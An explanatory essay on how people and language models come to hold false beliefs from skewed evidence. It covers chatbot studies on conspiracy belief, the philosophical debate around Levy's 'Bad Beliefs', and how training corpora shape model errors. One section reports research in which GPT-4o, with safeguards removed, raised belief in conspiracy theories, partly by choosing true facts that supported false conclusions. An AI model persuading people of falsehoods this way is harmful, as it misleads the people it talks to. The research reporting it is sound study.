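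The team has reported similar results for other beliefs. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found that belief fell among 1,224 believers, and *Dialogues on Democracy*, by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, found a reduction in false beliefs about elections. Much of this work comes from one group of researchers and their co-authors, as the list *Human-AI dialogue research* by Rand, Pennycook and Costello shows. More replications by outside researchers would make the size of the effect more certain.

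### Evidence for the wrong side

If people follow the evidence they receive, misleading evidence should lead them to false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model was no more persuasive when it argued against the theory than when it argued for it. On average, belief fell by 12.1 points in the first case and rose by 13.6 in the second. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger.

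In a third experiment, with 818 people, researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, partly because it sometimes refused or ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued against a theory, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points. The 4.6-point rise matters here because another AI system checked the claims in favour of the theories and rated only 5.9% as clearly false. Among the conversations in which the model argued for a theory, belief rose by 5.1 points in the quarter with the most accurate claims. The model could mislead people as the tobacco companies did, by choosing true facts that supported a false conclusion.

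The false beliefs were easy to correct, at least right away. In the first experiment, participants learned in a second conversation which claims had been false. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But they had held the new belief for only a few minutes, whereas the Germans in the 1996 survey had held theirs for half a century.

### Whether a changed answer is a changed belief

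All of these studies rely heavily on what people tell researchers, and people may give the answers they think someone wants. *Just the Facts* gives some idea of how much this matters for the chatbot results. In the version without facts, the model still told participants that their theory was false and tried to change their minds. Participants who only wanted to be agreeable had about as much reason to lower their ratings there as in the original version, but belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Telling participants in advance that the model would try to persuade them didn't increase the effect either. Politeness therefore probably explains only a minor part of the drop in belief.

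The effect persisted for two months, which also counts against mere politeness, though people can remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent. Chen and Yang tested this better by setting up the question about economic growth so that students earned most by giving their honest forecast. The forecasts still became more pessimistic. Students also reported taking money out of the stock market, but politeness could have influenced those reports too.

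The German survey has a different problem. Germans know that open antisemitism is unacceptable, so some respondents probably hid antisemitic views. If those who grew up under the Nazis hid them less than others did, the survey would exaggerate the difference between generations. Greater frankness in old age can't fully explain that difference, because the oldest respondents didn't give the most antisemitic answers.

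What people say publicly can differ from the belief they report in private. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their theory before and after talking to one of four newer models. When the model argued against the theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When it argued for the theory, none of the four models produced a statistically significant rise in that share, although three of them raised private belief by 16 to 23 points. Perhaps people are more careful about what they tell others than what they tell a researcher, or a higher belief rating may sometimes mean only that the theory now seems worth considering.

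### Finding better evidence without a researcher

The researchers in these experiments brought the new evidence to people and usually paid them to consider it. Anyone can now try a version of the conspiracy chatbot online, but Costello and colleagues thought in 2024 that few entrenched believers would be likely to seek out such a conversation.

A person who has given up one false belief may also be no better prepared for the next. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the chatbot on rumours about very recent events. After an attempt to assassinate Trump, the conversations lowered conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control groups, according to an earlier abstract. When a second attempt followed two months later, people who had talked to the chatbot were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories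 about it. In an experiment on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, however, the chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories about his death but did not make participants less inclined to see a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, directly tested whether talking with an AI system gives people a lasting ability to spot fake news. Over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake and discussed their judgements with the system. The discussions made them less likely to believe the fake headlines, but did not lastingly improve their ability to spot fakes without help.

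## Whether misled believers are reasoning well

People who believe conspiracy theories often become less confident when a chatbot gives them facts, and students in Beijing grew more pessimistic about the economy after reading foreign news. These people evidently respond to evidence, but they may still have reasoned badly before they saw it. Arguments about this often confuse a causal question with a normative one. The causal question is whether someone holds a false belief because of evidence or because of loyalty, self-interest or habit. The normative question is whether they are justified in holding it. A juror might vote to convict only because he dislikes the defendant, even though the evidence he heard would have justified a conviction. Another juror might rely only on the testimony and still be unjustified, because he gives far too much weight to a witness who saw the thief from across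 a dark street.

### Levy's defence of bad believers

In *Bad Beliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2022) takes the believer's side on both questions. He writes about people who reject climate science, vaccines or evolution, and who are much less isolated than Solomon. He calls a belief bad if it conflicts with the recognised authorities' view and the person holds it even though that view, or the evidence against the belief, is publicly available. Bad beliefs can therefore be true, and not all false beliefs are bad. Levy is an atheist, but he thinks a thoughtful person who knows the arguments can reasonably conclude that God exists. He began the book as an account of how people fall short of rationality, but changed his mind while writing it.

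He now thinks that bad beliefs are, in central cases, "the product of genuinely and wholly rational processes". He compares the believer to a tourist who gets lost by correctly reading a map that pranksters have altered.

Levy starts from the fact that nobody, not even a climate scientist, can assess all the evidence on a subject like climate change. Everyone has to rely on other people, and what other people believe is itself evidence. Levy calls it higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable the direct evidence is and how others are responding to it. People often supply it without saying anything. If a man's neighbours go about their lives without worrying about the climate, he has some reason to think there is little to worry about. He also considers the beliefs of people like him and people he respects. Those who accept climate science do the same, but they know and respect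 different people.

Suppose a man starts at even odds on whether human activity is warming the planet. He suspects that scientists would say so for political reasons even if it were false, so he gives their consensus a likelihood ratio of only 2. His friends, his pastor and his news channel all say it is false, and he gives their agreement a ratio of 6 the other way. This leaves him at odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If he had given the scientists a ratio of 50, he would have reached 89%. His multiplication is correct in both cases. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) locates the mistake in people's false background beliefs about who is reliable, and he thinks they are not to blame for those beliefs.

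Levy offers the rapid acceptance of same-sex marriage in the United States as a likely example of people following one another. Opposition fell from 60% of adults in 2004 to 31% in 2019, and opinion shifted in every age group, so young people replacing old ones can't explain most of the change. Each person who changed their mind gave others like them another reason to do the same. But acceptance would have spread in the same way if people had only wanted to fit in, so we can't tell from the polling whether they were following evidence.

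The case of Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman, is a little more informative. He came to accept climate science partly because scientists in Antarctica showed him their evidence. Levy suspects that living alongside them and coming to trust them also helped. Endorsing the science lost Inglis his party's support and his seat, so his new belief is hard to explain as party loyalty.

### Why trust people like oneself?

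The man's conclusion is reasonable only if he has good reason to trust his friends so much more than the scientists. Alex Worsnip, in a review also titled *Bad Beliefs*, thinks Levy fails to show that he does. Most people who deny climate change know that many of their fellow citizens accept it. If such a man had grown up in another family or gone to another school, the people like him would have believed the opposite. His upbringing has no bearing on who is reliable.

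Levy answers that people who don't share my values may want to exploit me, so people on my side are likely to be more trustworthy towards me. He cites experiments in which people gave more weight to testimony from those who seemed to wish them well. Worsnip replies that politicians exploit their own supporters too, and that a sincere friend can be badly informed. If a friend never lies but knows nothing about the climate, his opinion on it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

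Worsnip agrees that laypeople find it very hard to tell real experts from impostors, but concludes that someone who can't tell which of two conflicting sources to believe should suspend judgement. That could excuse the man for not accepting climate science, but it wouldn't justify him in rejecting it.

In *Response to Commentators*, Levy explains further why a conservative might reasonably trust her friends on this subject. Her friends listen to politicians and news channels, and she has good reason to think these sources hear from genuine experts. Her confidence would fall if experts she trusted began to disagree, or if fewer people around her held the belief. So she is relying on a network that she thinks passes on and tests what experts say.

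Such a network adds evidence only if its members contribute something of their own. Dutilh Novaes (2023), in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, objects that opinions in closely connected groups are often not independent, and that people with something to gain can flood a network with misleading messages. Levy replies that people who simply repeat whatever they hear are extremely rare, because everyone considers whether a claim is plausible. This is only partly reassuring, because many participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments double-counted repeated information even though they knew exactly who was repeating whom. And if people judge plausibility by what their group already believes, they will pass on the stories that fit and drop the others, much as news of successful rainmaking spreads further than news of failure.

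Levy accepts that, on his view, whether a person's network leads back to real experts is a matter of luck. People in a bad network would have an equally convincing explanation of why their network was the good one.

### Vigilance and loyalty

The philosopher Dan Williams, one of the critics Levy answers, thinks people are too discerning for Levy's explanation to work. They consider how plausible a group's opinion is, how independently its members formed it, how competent and well-meaning the members are, and how much harm a mistake would do. Psychologists call this epistemic vigilance. Williams thinks incentives explain why such careful people hold on to political falsehoods that anyone could look up. In his view, bad beliefs arise where mistakes do the believer little harm and bias benefits them.

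A farmer who is wrong about when to sow loses his crop. If he is wrong about global warming, his vote and his truck make no noticeable difference to the climate, but he might lose friends by telling them he is worried about it. The social scientist Dan Kahan uses the term identity-protective cognition for the resulting habit of putting attachment to a group ahead of forming accurate beliefs. In a version of this view published in the science magazine Nautilus, people seek out arguments for the picture of the world they prefer, and mostly aren't dupes of propaganda. *The Social Roots of Irrationality* concludes that societies could improve people's thinking by changing which kinds of thinking they reward.

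Levy agrees that people keep bad beliefs mainly where mistakes do them little harm in the short term, because in his view a harmful mistake would alert them that something was wrong. He denies that politics is special. People also greatly overestimate how well they understand flush toilets and piano keys, apparently because they confuse what their community knows with what they know themselves, and nobody has a partisan reason for that. But this is a different kind of error, because someone who can't explain how a toilet works rarely holds a firm false theory of it and doesn't usually defend one against experts.

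Williams also points to evidence that people with more knowledge and ability sometimes do worse on politically charged subjects. Levy suggests that these people may know their side's beliefs better, and so defer to them more accurately. That may well be true, but people who are loyal to their side would also want to know what it believes.

Williams thinks Levy's view also has ugly consequences. On that view, if the authorities in a society teach white supremacy and most people accept it, a layperson there would be rational to believe it. Mary Wollstonecraft would seem to have been irrational to reject the view of educated people in the eighteenth century that women were intellectually inferior.

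Levy accepts the first of these consequences, pointing out that oppression produces evidence in its own favour. Members of the dominant group may meet oppressed people only where those people have to act servile, and people in a society that crowds its poor into slums will easily find signs that the poor are dirty and grasping. But he doesn't think Wollstonecraft was irrational. She was in a rare position that made it reasonable for her to give orthodox opinion less weight than most women did. Levy borrows an argument from the philosopher Charles Mills to explain why such positions are rare. Segregation allowed black Americans to compare experiences and test ideas with people they had good reason to trust, while white women lived apart from one another and had fewer chances to do so.

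Some bad beliefs seem too poorly supported for this defence to work. A 2020 Ipsos poll found that half of Americans either believed QAnon, a conspiracy theory about satanic child abusers in high office, or were unsure whether it was true. Levy argues in *It's our epistemic environment, not our attitude toward truth, that matters* that fewer people believe clearly false things than surveys suggest, because people often report beliefs they don't hold, to annoy others, to support their side or for fun. Some of the survey answers are surely insincere, but Edgar Welch seems to have been sincere, since he took a rifle to the pizza restaurant. If Levy could dismiss any badly supported belief as a pretence, no example could count against him, so he needs a way to detect pretence that doesn't depend on how poor the evidence is.

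### Influences that may not involve evidence at all

Stephen Gadsby, in another paper called *Bad Beliefs*, argues that some of the processes behind these beliefs are arational, meaning that they don't respond to evidence at all and are neither rational nor irrational. His clearest example comes from experiments in which Melnikoff and Strohminger assigned people to defend or prosecute a man charged with embezzlement. Those assigned to defend him thought better of his character and were more inclined to believe him innocent. They were only preparing for a game in which defenders would press the space bar when the word "GUILTY" appeared and prosecutors would press it for "INNOCENT", and they had not made or heard any arguments for him. The effect persisted when the researchers rewarded accuracy and when they warned participants about bias.

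Repetition may work in a similar way. People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The effect persists when fact-checkers have marked the statement as disputed and when it conflicts with the reader's politics. Gadsby argues that either of these should cancel the effect if people were deferring to a trusted source.

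He also discusses an older experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. Participants read made-up words, supposedly from the Hopi language, each with a definition. They then learned whether the definition was true or false, and were sometimes interrupted. Interruption made them more likely to remember false definitions as true, but no more likely to remember true ones as false. On one reading, people automatically believe whatever they understand and reject it only afterwards, if they have the time.

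Levy has little confidence in Gilbert's experiment because it used a small sample and predates the practice of registering plans in advance. Later research also suggests that automatic acceptance happens, if at all, only when people know nothing about the subject and have no reason to care. He takes the illusory truth effect more seriously because researchers have replicated it, but he considers it fairly rational. A claim is more likely to be true when more sources make it, and familiarity is a rough sign of how many have. He concedes that the effect of preparing to defend someone may be arational, meaning that norms of good reasoning don't apply to it.

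Dutilh Novaes agrees that people treat prominence and repetition as signs of truth, but denies that this makes it rational to do so. People can't tell from a claim's familiarity whether five people each checked it or one person repeated it five times, and anyone who has the means to repeat a message can exploit this.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Employees tend to keep the default pension contribution in their contract. Levy thinks they take the default as a recommendation, and points out that a default of 98% of salary would make people think that whoever wrote the contract was incompetent. Gadsby suggests testing this by telling employees that a computer picked the default at random. If they keep it anyway, they aren't treating it as evidence. In his reply, Levy predicts that people would be discerning in a good test of this kind.

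Similar tests could separate the explanations of political beliefs:

| Change | If evidence explains the belief | If loyalty explains it | If an arational process explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay people for correct answers | Little change, since they have no new evidence | Answers move towards the truth | Little change |
| Tell them in confidence that many in their group privately disagree | Belief weakens | Little change while the group still punishes dissent | Little change |
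| Show them that a familiar claim came from a random generator | The claim loses its extra credibility | It keeps it if the claim is welcome | It keeps it |

Paying people for accurate answers wouldn't be enough to show whether they are reasoning well. People whose answers improve may have stopped pretending without changing their minds. If the answers stay the same, the cause could be misleading evidence or an arational process, since the effect on Harris's defenders also persisted despite rewards for accuracy. Loyal people might also have avoided the relevant facts for so long that they no longer know the right answer.

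A change of group is also hard to interpret. If a left-leaning scientist moved to a conservative town and made friends there, Levy would expect her views to shift gradually, because the behaviour of people she respects gives her evidence. Williams could expect the same shift because her new friends reward different opinions. An experiment to separate these explanations would have to change what people hear without changing what their friends reward, or the reverse. The confidential news about private disagreement changes only what people hear.

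The experiments on real beliefs partly support the explanation based on evidence. In the chatbot study that removed the facts from the conversation, most of the effect disappeared, and believers whose friends and family agreed with them still became less confident. The Fox News viewers are harder to explain this way, because they learned that their channel filtered its coverage and mostly went back to it. Different explanations may be right for different people, or even for the same person. *Belief* describes people as both remarkably gullible and able to reject implausible claims, and argues against reducing belief to vigilance or signalling alone. Evidence is enough to explain Solomon's belief, since he gains little from holding it, but not why the slaveholder Brisbane went on defending slavery.

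### Being rational and being right

Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree with Levy that improving people's sources does more good than trying to make each person a better critical thinker, but they worry that his defence of deference will discredit this approach. They read him as concluding that an individual is rational to defer because deference makes groups successful.

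Levy's discussion of human culture explains why they read him this way. In one experiment he describes, someone pulled in sweets using a rake with its tines pointing down, and many sweets slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, while children tended to copy what they had seen. Levy argues that this readiness to copy lets people inherit techniques that nobody fully understands and build on them over generations. But a habit can benefit a group without giving any member a good reason for a particular belief.

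Simpson and Handfield also doubt that unquestioning deference is good for groups. Levy describes nineteenth-century explorers who dismissed dietary advice from indigenous people that would have saved lives, and he presents this as a failure to rely on others. Simpson and Handfield point out that the explorers relied on others for almost everything, including navigation, but not on outsiders. A community also needs people who try new ideas as well as people who use what it already knows, and the more conformist the community, the more useful a doubter is. Someone also has to decide which sources are credible before anyone can improve the supply of information.

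In his 2025 reply, Levy denies that he ever defined rationality by success. For most of history, people who trusted doctors got no closer to the truth about medicine, but he thinks they were almost certainly rational to trust them. His argument depends on the claim that other people's opinions are evidence, not on the material about copying, which shows how well deference can work. His book largely supports him. It describes relying on others as ecologically rational, meaning that it tends to work well in practice, and separately claims that it is "also directly rational". Levy admits that the prominence of the copying material partly caused the confusion.

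He also denies recommending unquestioning deference. People automatically check whether a speaker seems competent and honest and whether the claim is plausible, a habit they learn as they grow up. Voters, for example, favour the first name on a ballot only when they know nothing else about the candidates. He values dissent too, but thinks experts should dissent within their own narrow fields and take other people's word elsewhere.

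Simpson and Handfield test this view with the case of a man in a doomsday cult. His clever, charismatic leader has predicted the end of the world. The date passes, and the leader explains why it will happen in a year instead. An outsider who seems as credible as the leader tells the man that he has joined a cult. Simpson and Handfield think he should notice that something is wrong and stop trusting the leader, even if he can't find the flaw in the leader's astronomy.

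Levy rejects any general rule that people should distrust a source whenever they think they have caught it making excuses. Climate sceptics make this accusation when they claim that cold winters forced scientists to replace the term "global warming" with "climate change". Laypeople who think they have found such a flaw in expert testimony should usually conclude that they are the ones mistaken. This is sensible advice for someone who listens to climatologists but terrible advice for the cult member, and Levy concedes that a person may be unable to tell from his own perspective which of the two he resembles.

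But the cult member doesn't need to judge the excuse, because he has seen the prediction fail. Suppose he was 90% sure that the leader was a true prophet, and thought a true prophet would get such a date right 95% of the time. If a false prophet is certain to be wrong about it, his confidence should now be

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.05}{0.9\times 0.05+0.1\times 1}\approx 31\%$$

A second failure would bring it down to about 2%. If he had thought that true prophets get dates right only 60% of the time, the first failure would leave him 78% sure. So a Bayesian can stay in the cult for a while only if he never expected its prophecies to be very reliable. If he was confident about the date and raises his tolerance for failure after the day has passed, he is no longer following Bayes' rule, and Levy's defence doesn't apply to him.

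### Prejudice and justification

A belief caused by evidence may still be unjustified. Begby's argument that prejudice can be justified rests on evidentialism. In the version McKenna describes, a belief is justified to the extent that the evidence a person has, or should have, supports it. Jonny's classroom and teachers give him evidence that boys are better at maths, so he may be justified in believing this, although it is false.

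Begby argues that Jonny is more than excused for his belief. A tired man who misreads his evidence may also be blameless, but his belief is unjustified because the evidence doesn't support it. Jonny has done something right that the tired man hasn't, and McKenna thinks even Begby's opponents should find some term of approval for that.

Some philosophers would demand more evidence for beliefs that can wrong people. Begby answers that a person could meet the higher standard too. If the threshold for an insulting belief rose from 95% to 99%, Solomon would still meet it, because his five neighbours' testimony brings him to 99.6%. Raising the threshold alone wouldn't help him, though a stricter standard might have if it had made him ask whether the five were independent.

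McKenna mainly objects that evidentialism leaves out something important. He borrows an example from Charles Mills, in which a society has collectively forgotten a genocide it committed. Its members' false beliefs about their past may fit all the evidence they have, but something has plainly gone wrong with those beliefs, and with people whose situation makes them wrong about the whole subject. McKenna also finds Begby's approach too focused on individuals, since the most useful criticism may be of the group that did the forgetting.

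Begby distinguishes blame from liability. If Solomon refuses to hire a woman as his bookkeeper because of a justified but false belief, he isn't to blame for the harm, but he can still be liable for it and owe her something to put it right. On this view, she doesn't have to show that Solomon reasoned badly to have a complaint against him.

### Radha and the externalists

Amia Srinivasan takes a harsher view of the belief of Radha, who thinks she deserves her husband's beatings because everyone she knows thinks so. Srinivasan defends externalism, the view that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts the believer has no access to, such as whether the process that produced it tends to lead to the truth. Radha's belief comes from an ideology that would convince women they deserved beatings whether or not they did, so Srinivasan considers it unjustified, though Radha has done nothing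 wrong in forming it.

Srinivasan contrasts Radha with Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who has dinner with a friend's family. The friend's father is polite, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist, and can't say what gave her that impression. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up real signs of it. If justification depended only on the reasons a person could give, Radha would be better justified than Nour, because she can at least cite everyone she knows. Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is the better justified one.

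Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is available from the believer's own point of view. They can compare Radha with a second woman who hears equally unanimous testimony from equally trusted people on another subject, where the testimony is true. If the second woman is justified and Radha isn't, two people who reasoned the same way from equally good grounds get different verdicts because of something neither could detect. Internalists can add that the fault lies with Radha's husband and the people who taught her to accept his violence, and that calling her belief unjustified seems to place the fault with her instead.

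An externalist can answer that the verdict is not a reproach, just as a doctor who tells a patient that her thermometer is broken isn't accusing her of misreading it. Like the doctor's remark, the verdict is useful as a warning that other people shouldn't rely on what Radha says she deserves, however sincerely she says it.

Externalists have their own difficulty, which is deciding which process to assess. Suppose Solomon has formed a thousand beliefs by listening to his neighbours, and 950 are true. Twenty are about women, and only two of those are true. His belief about women is justified if the process is "believing one's neighbours", which is 95% reliable, but not if it is "believing one's neighbours about women", which is 10% reliable. For Radha's case the narrower description seems natural, because an ideology distorts testimony on particular subjects. But an outsider can choose that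 description only because he already knows which subjects are distorted.

Externalists and internalists can agree on everything that happened to Radha and still disagree about the word "justified". She has not been careless or unreasonable, but her way of forming beliefs doesn't put her in touch with the truth. Internalism fits the first assessment, and externalism fits the second.

### Whether believers should have looked further

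A critic might grant that Solomon responded properly to his evidence but say that he should have looked for more. Some philosophers defend a general duty to seek evidence that bears on one's beliefs. Begby's evidentialism allows for this objection, since it counts evidence a person should have had. But Solomon has no time to check all of his thousand beliefs, and the duty doesn't specify which ones he should check. From his point of view, the belief about women is among the least promising to check.

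By the end of his conversations with the five neighbours, he gives a probability of 1/244 to the claim that women are equally capable. A Bayesian can't expect an inquiry to move his opinion in a particular direction, since the probabilities he might end up with must average out to the one he has now. So if he currently gives a claim probability *p*, then by his own estimate

$$P(\text{inquiry raises it to at least }50\%)\le \frac{p}{0.5}=2p$$

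For Solomon this is at most 1 in 122, however good the inquiry, so he could reasonably spend the week checking his grain prices instead. If he did look into it, the obvious way would be to ask a sixth neighbour, who would make him even more certain.

Levy raises a more general problem, which is that people use their existing beliefs, including the ones that need correcting, to decide what to look up. He thinks we therefore can't usually expect people to leave the network they trust. He even defends some refusals to listen, and ignores climate sceptics himself because hearing them would only lower his confidence in a belief he has excellent reason to hold.

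That defence is too generous to people in power. Gadsby describes how President Lyndon Johnson fired those who disagreed with him, and how President George W. Bush refused to meet people who doubted that the Iraq war could succeed, including some with first-hand experience of it. Levy considers this arational at worst, since each president correctly believed that listening to opponents would make him less confident. But a decision to go on fighting a war needs the best available evidence, and Bush had access to people who could supply it. Gadsby contrasts these presidents with someone who picks his drinking companions for their jokes, which isn't irrational even though they may well influence his beliefs.

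Saint-Croix's norm of self-stewardship, which applies to cases like these, makes people responsible for looking after the evidence they form beliefs from, as well as for responding to it properly. This is better than a duty just to gather more evidence, because in a skewed environment the kind of evidence a person adds matters more than the amount. For instance, a reader of the weekly list of immigrants' crimes needs the figures for citizens more than another week's list. Worsnip mentions feminist philosophers who suggest that privileged people should take the testimony of people unlike themselves especially seriously. This rule would help Solomon in particular, and it is nearly the opposite of asking what people like oneself believe.

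A good steward still has to know, or at least suspect, that something is missing. A newspaper reader can know that editors select stories, and can look up the crime figures in a few minutes. Gadsby points out that people now have considerable control over what they see online, because the algorithms that choose it respond to their clicks. Solomon, in his village, has much less information to work with, and Radha has the least. She would have to suspect nearly everyone she trusts, and her husband might beat her for asking. Self-stewardship therefore gives us good grounds to criticise Bush and the careless newspaper reader, but it does very little to help the people whose evidence is most distorted. It would be cruel to hold Radha to it, since other people would have to bring her the evidence.

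## How a skewed corpus produces a model's errors

Like Radha, a language model depends on other people for its evidence, since its developers choose the corpus. Finding that a model repeats a falsehood common in its corpus isn't enough to show that it errs as misled people do. The obvious explanation is that the model learned the falsehood there, but models also make mistakes that no skew in the corpus can explain.

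A model errs through the same mechanism as the distant listener who hears mostly about successful rainmaking if its corpus over-represents a falsehood, its answers follow the corpus, and nothing in its training corrects for the over-representation. It must also be true that more text with the same skew doesn't help, but balanced text does.

The effect of balanced text is the most informative of these, because a model that gave a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the skew would keep giving it. People don't always correct their beliefs when the skew ends either. Many Germans who grew up under the Nazis, for example, stayed antisemitic for decades after the propaganda stopped.

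### What the training objective rewards

Suppose that every document in a corpus that discusses swallowed chewing gum says either that it stays in the stomach for seven years, which is false, or that it passes through within days. The false version appears in 80% of them. If a model gives the false ending a probability of *q* and the true ending 1 − *q*, its average loss in bits is

$$L(q)=-0.8\log_2 q-0.2\log_2(1-q)$$

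This is lowest where 0.8/*q* = 0.2/(1 − *q*), so the best value of *q* is 0.8, with a loss of 0.72 bits. A model that gave both endings the same probability would have a loss of 1 bit, and one that gave the true ending a probability of 0.8 would have a loss of 1.92 bits. So even if a model started out with the right answer, training on this corpus would push it towards the wrong one. (The loss above 0.72 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, which also determines where the distant listener's belief settles.)

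The 80% may be quite different from the share of people who believe the falsehood. If only half of people believe it, but believers are four times as likely as the others to write about it, the formula for the rainmakers gives the same 80%.

How often the model outputs the falsehood depends on how the software chooses an ending from the model's probabilities. If it picks at random according to those probabilities, the model gives the false ending eight times in ten. If it always picks the most likely ending, the model gives the false one every time, even if only 51% of the documents contained it. Many systems use a method in between, controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the false ending's probability from 0.8 to 0.94.

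More text of the same composition only makes the model's estimate of the 80% more precise. In this respect the model is more like the distant listener, who settles on a wrong figure, than Solomon, whose confidence rises with every neighbour. But the listener wanted to know about rain, while the model's 0.8 correctly forecasts what a writer in this corpus will say. It becomes an error only when somebody takes it as an answer about digestion. Inferring how people came to write the documents lowers the model's loss only where it helps to predict the text.

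The example leaves out the words that come before the sentence. If medical textbooks nearly always give the true ending, then the true ending is the best prediction after a passage that reads like a textbook, so a model could learn to treat sources differently.

It also assumes that all the false documents agree. Suppose they are spread evenly over eight falsehoods. Each falsehood then has a probability of 0.1 and the truth has 0.2, so software that always picks the most likely ending outputs the truth every time, even though 80% of the documents are false. A skewed corpus is therefore most harmful when it contains a coherent error, meaning a falsehood that one consistent rule produces.

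### Whether training favours truth at equal frequency

If only frequency mattered, a model trained on equal amounts of true and false text would give each half of the probability. But training might also favour the truth, because a correct method for solving equations works on every equation, whereas a model has to memorise arbitrary mistakes one at a time. Konstantin Krestnikov (2026) tested this possibility in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

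He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the mistakes were random, so a solution that should end in 2*x* + 15 might end in 2*x* + 11. In the other, they were coherent, meaning that the wrong solutions to every problem of a given type contained the same mistake, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

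Researchers usually score such models by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution and checking which gets the higher probability. This is misleading if a mistake can take many forms. In Krestnikov's main corpus, a random mistake could take twelve forms on average. A model that can't predict which one will appear could give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The correct solution would win every comparison, even though the model gave the truth no more than its share. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that his generator could have produced:

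$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would give the correct solution a share of exactly 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far smaller than today's large commercial models, gave it a share of 59.0%. This modest advantage looks much larger in the pairwise test, where the correct solution won 87.4% of the comparisons.

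In three smaller models the share was below 50%, but the measure gives too low a figure at those sizes. Small models also give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the corpus. On a related set of problems, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64% even when its corpus contained no errors. In a separate corpus where each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million.

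The advantage disappeared when the errors were coherent. The correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% in the four models. It was below 50% largely because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings are more probable. After Krestnikov allowed for length, the share was within a percentage point of 50% in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. He got a similar result with Wikipedia when he consistently replaced names in half of the training text, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models gave the original version of new paragraphs the higher probability slightly less than half the time.

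A single consistent false rule evidently doesn't always remove the correct solution's advantage. In the one exception, the rule added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6% in the smallest, which Krestnikov can't explain.

The two kinds of error also differed when they outnumbered the truth. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a share of 36% in the 86-million-parameter model, where frequency alone predicts 20%. With coherent errors, frequency decided the outcome. Krestnikov tested this only in his smallest model:

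| Correct to false solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the false solution got the higher probability |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 53% |
| 40 to 60 | 72% |
| 30 to 70 | 85% |
| 20 to 80 | 90% |

The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. A model that had learned the proportions perfectly would always give the false solution the higher probability, even at a ratio of 40 correct to 60 false. This model presumably overestimated some probabilities and underestimated others, so it usually, but not always, favored the more common solution.

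Coherent errors also affect what the models write. Krestnikov gave 500 test problems to 86-million-parameter models trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The models solved 52.8% of the problems when the errors in their training data were random and 35.5% when the errors were coherent.

One independent author did all of this work, using small models and mostly artificial text, and he makes no claims about commercial systems. He has also withdrawn several claims from an earlier version, including his explanation of the effect. He had argued that training favours the truth because a correct system compresses better, meaning that it takes less space to describe. His main evidence was that replacing one false rule with two raised the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. But when he counted all the wrong solutions, the correct solution's share was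 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two. If he was right, making a false rule longer to describe should have raised the correct solution's share, but in another experiment it did not. Although compression is still in the title, he now treats it as an interpretation that he hasn't measured.

A further experiment suggests that the effect of an error depends on whether a model can predict it. Krestnikov used one digit of each problem to determine which of ten wrong amounts the corpus added to the answer. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share fell to 43%, compared with 55% for random errors. He cautions that the model may just have become less sure of the arithmetic. It still gave the correct solution more probability than the wrong solution selected by the digit.

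The surviving results fit the arithmetic of the chewing-gum example fairly well. Training on text gave the truth a small advantage over scattered mistakes but, with one exception, no advantage over a consistent falsehood. Solomon's neighbours are much like a source of consistent falsehood, since they all make the same mistake about women.

### Popular misconceptions

Researchers rarely know what share of the relevant documents in an ordinary corpus assert a falsehood, but they can ask a model questions that many people get wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 such questions on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. GPT-3, then one of the leading models, answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis.

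Lin and her co-authors define an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. They contrast this with GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. GPT-3 got this wrong because it had not learned multiplication well enough, so a larger model should do better. But a larger model should do worse on popular misconceptions, because it predicts what people write more accurately.

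The results in 2021 agreed with this prediction. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who could look things up online.

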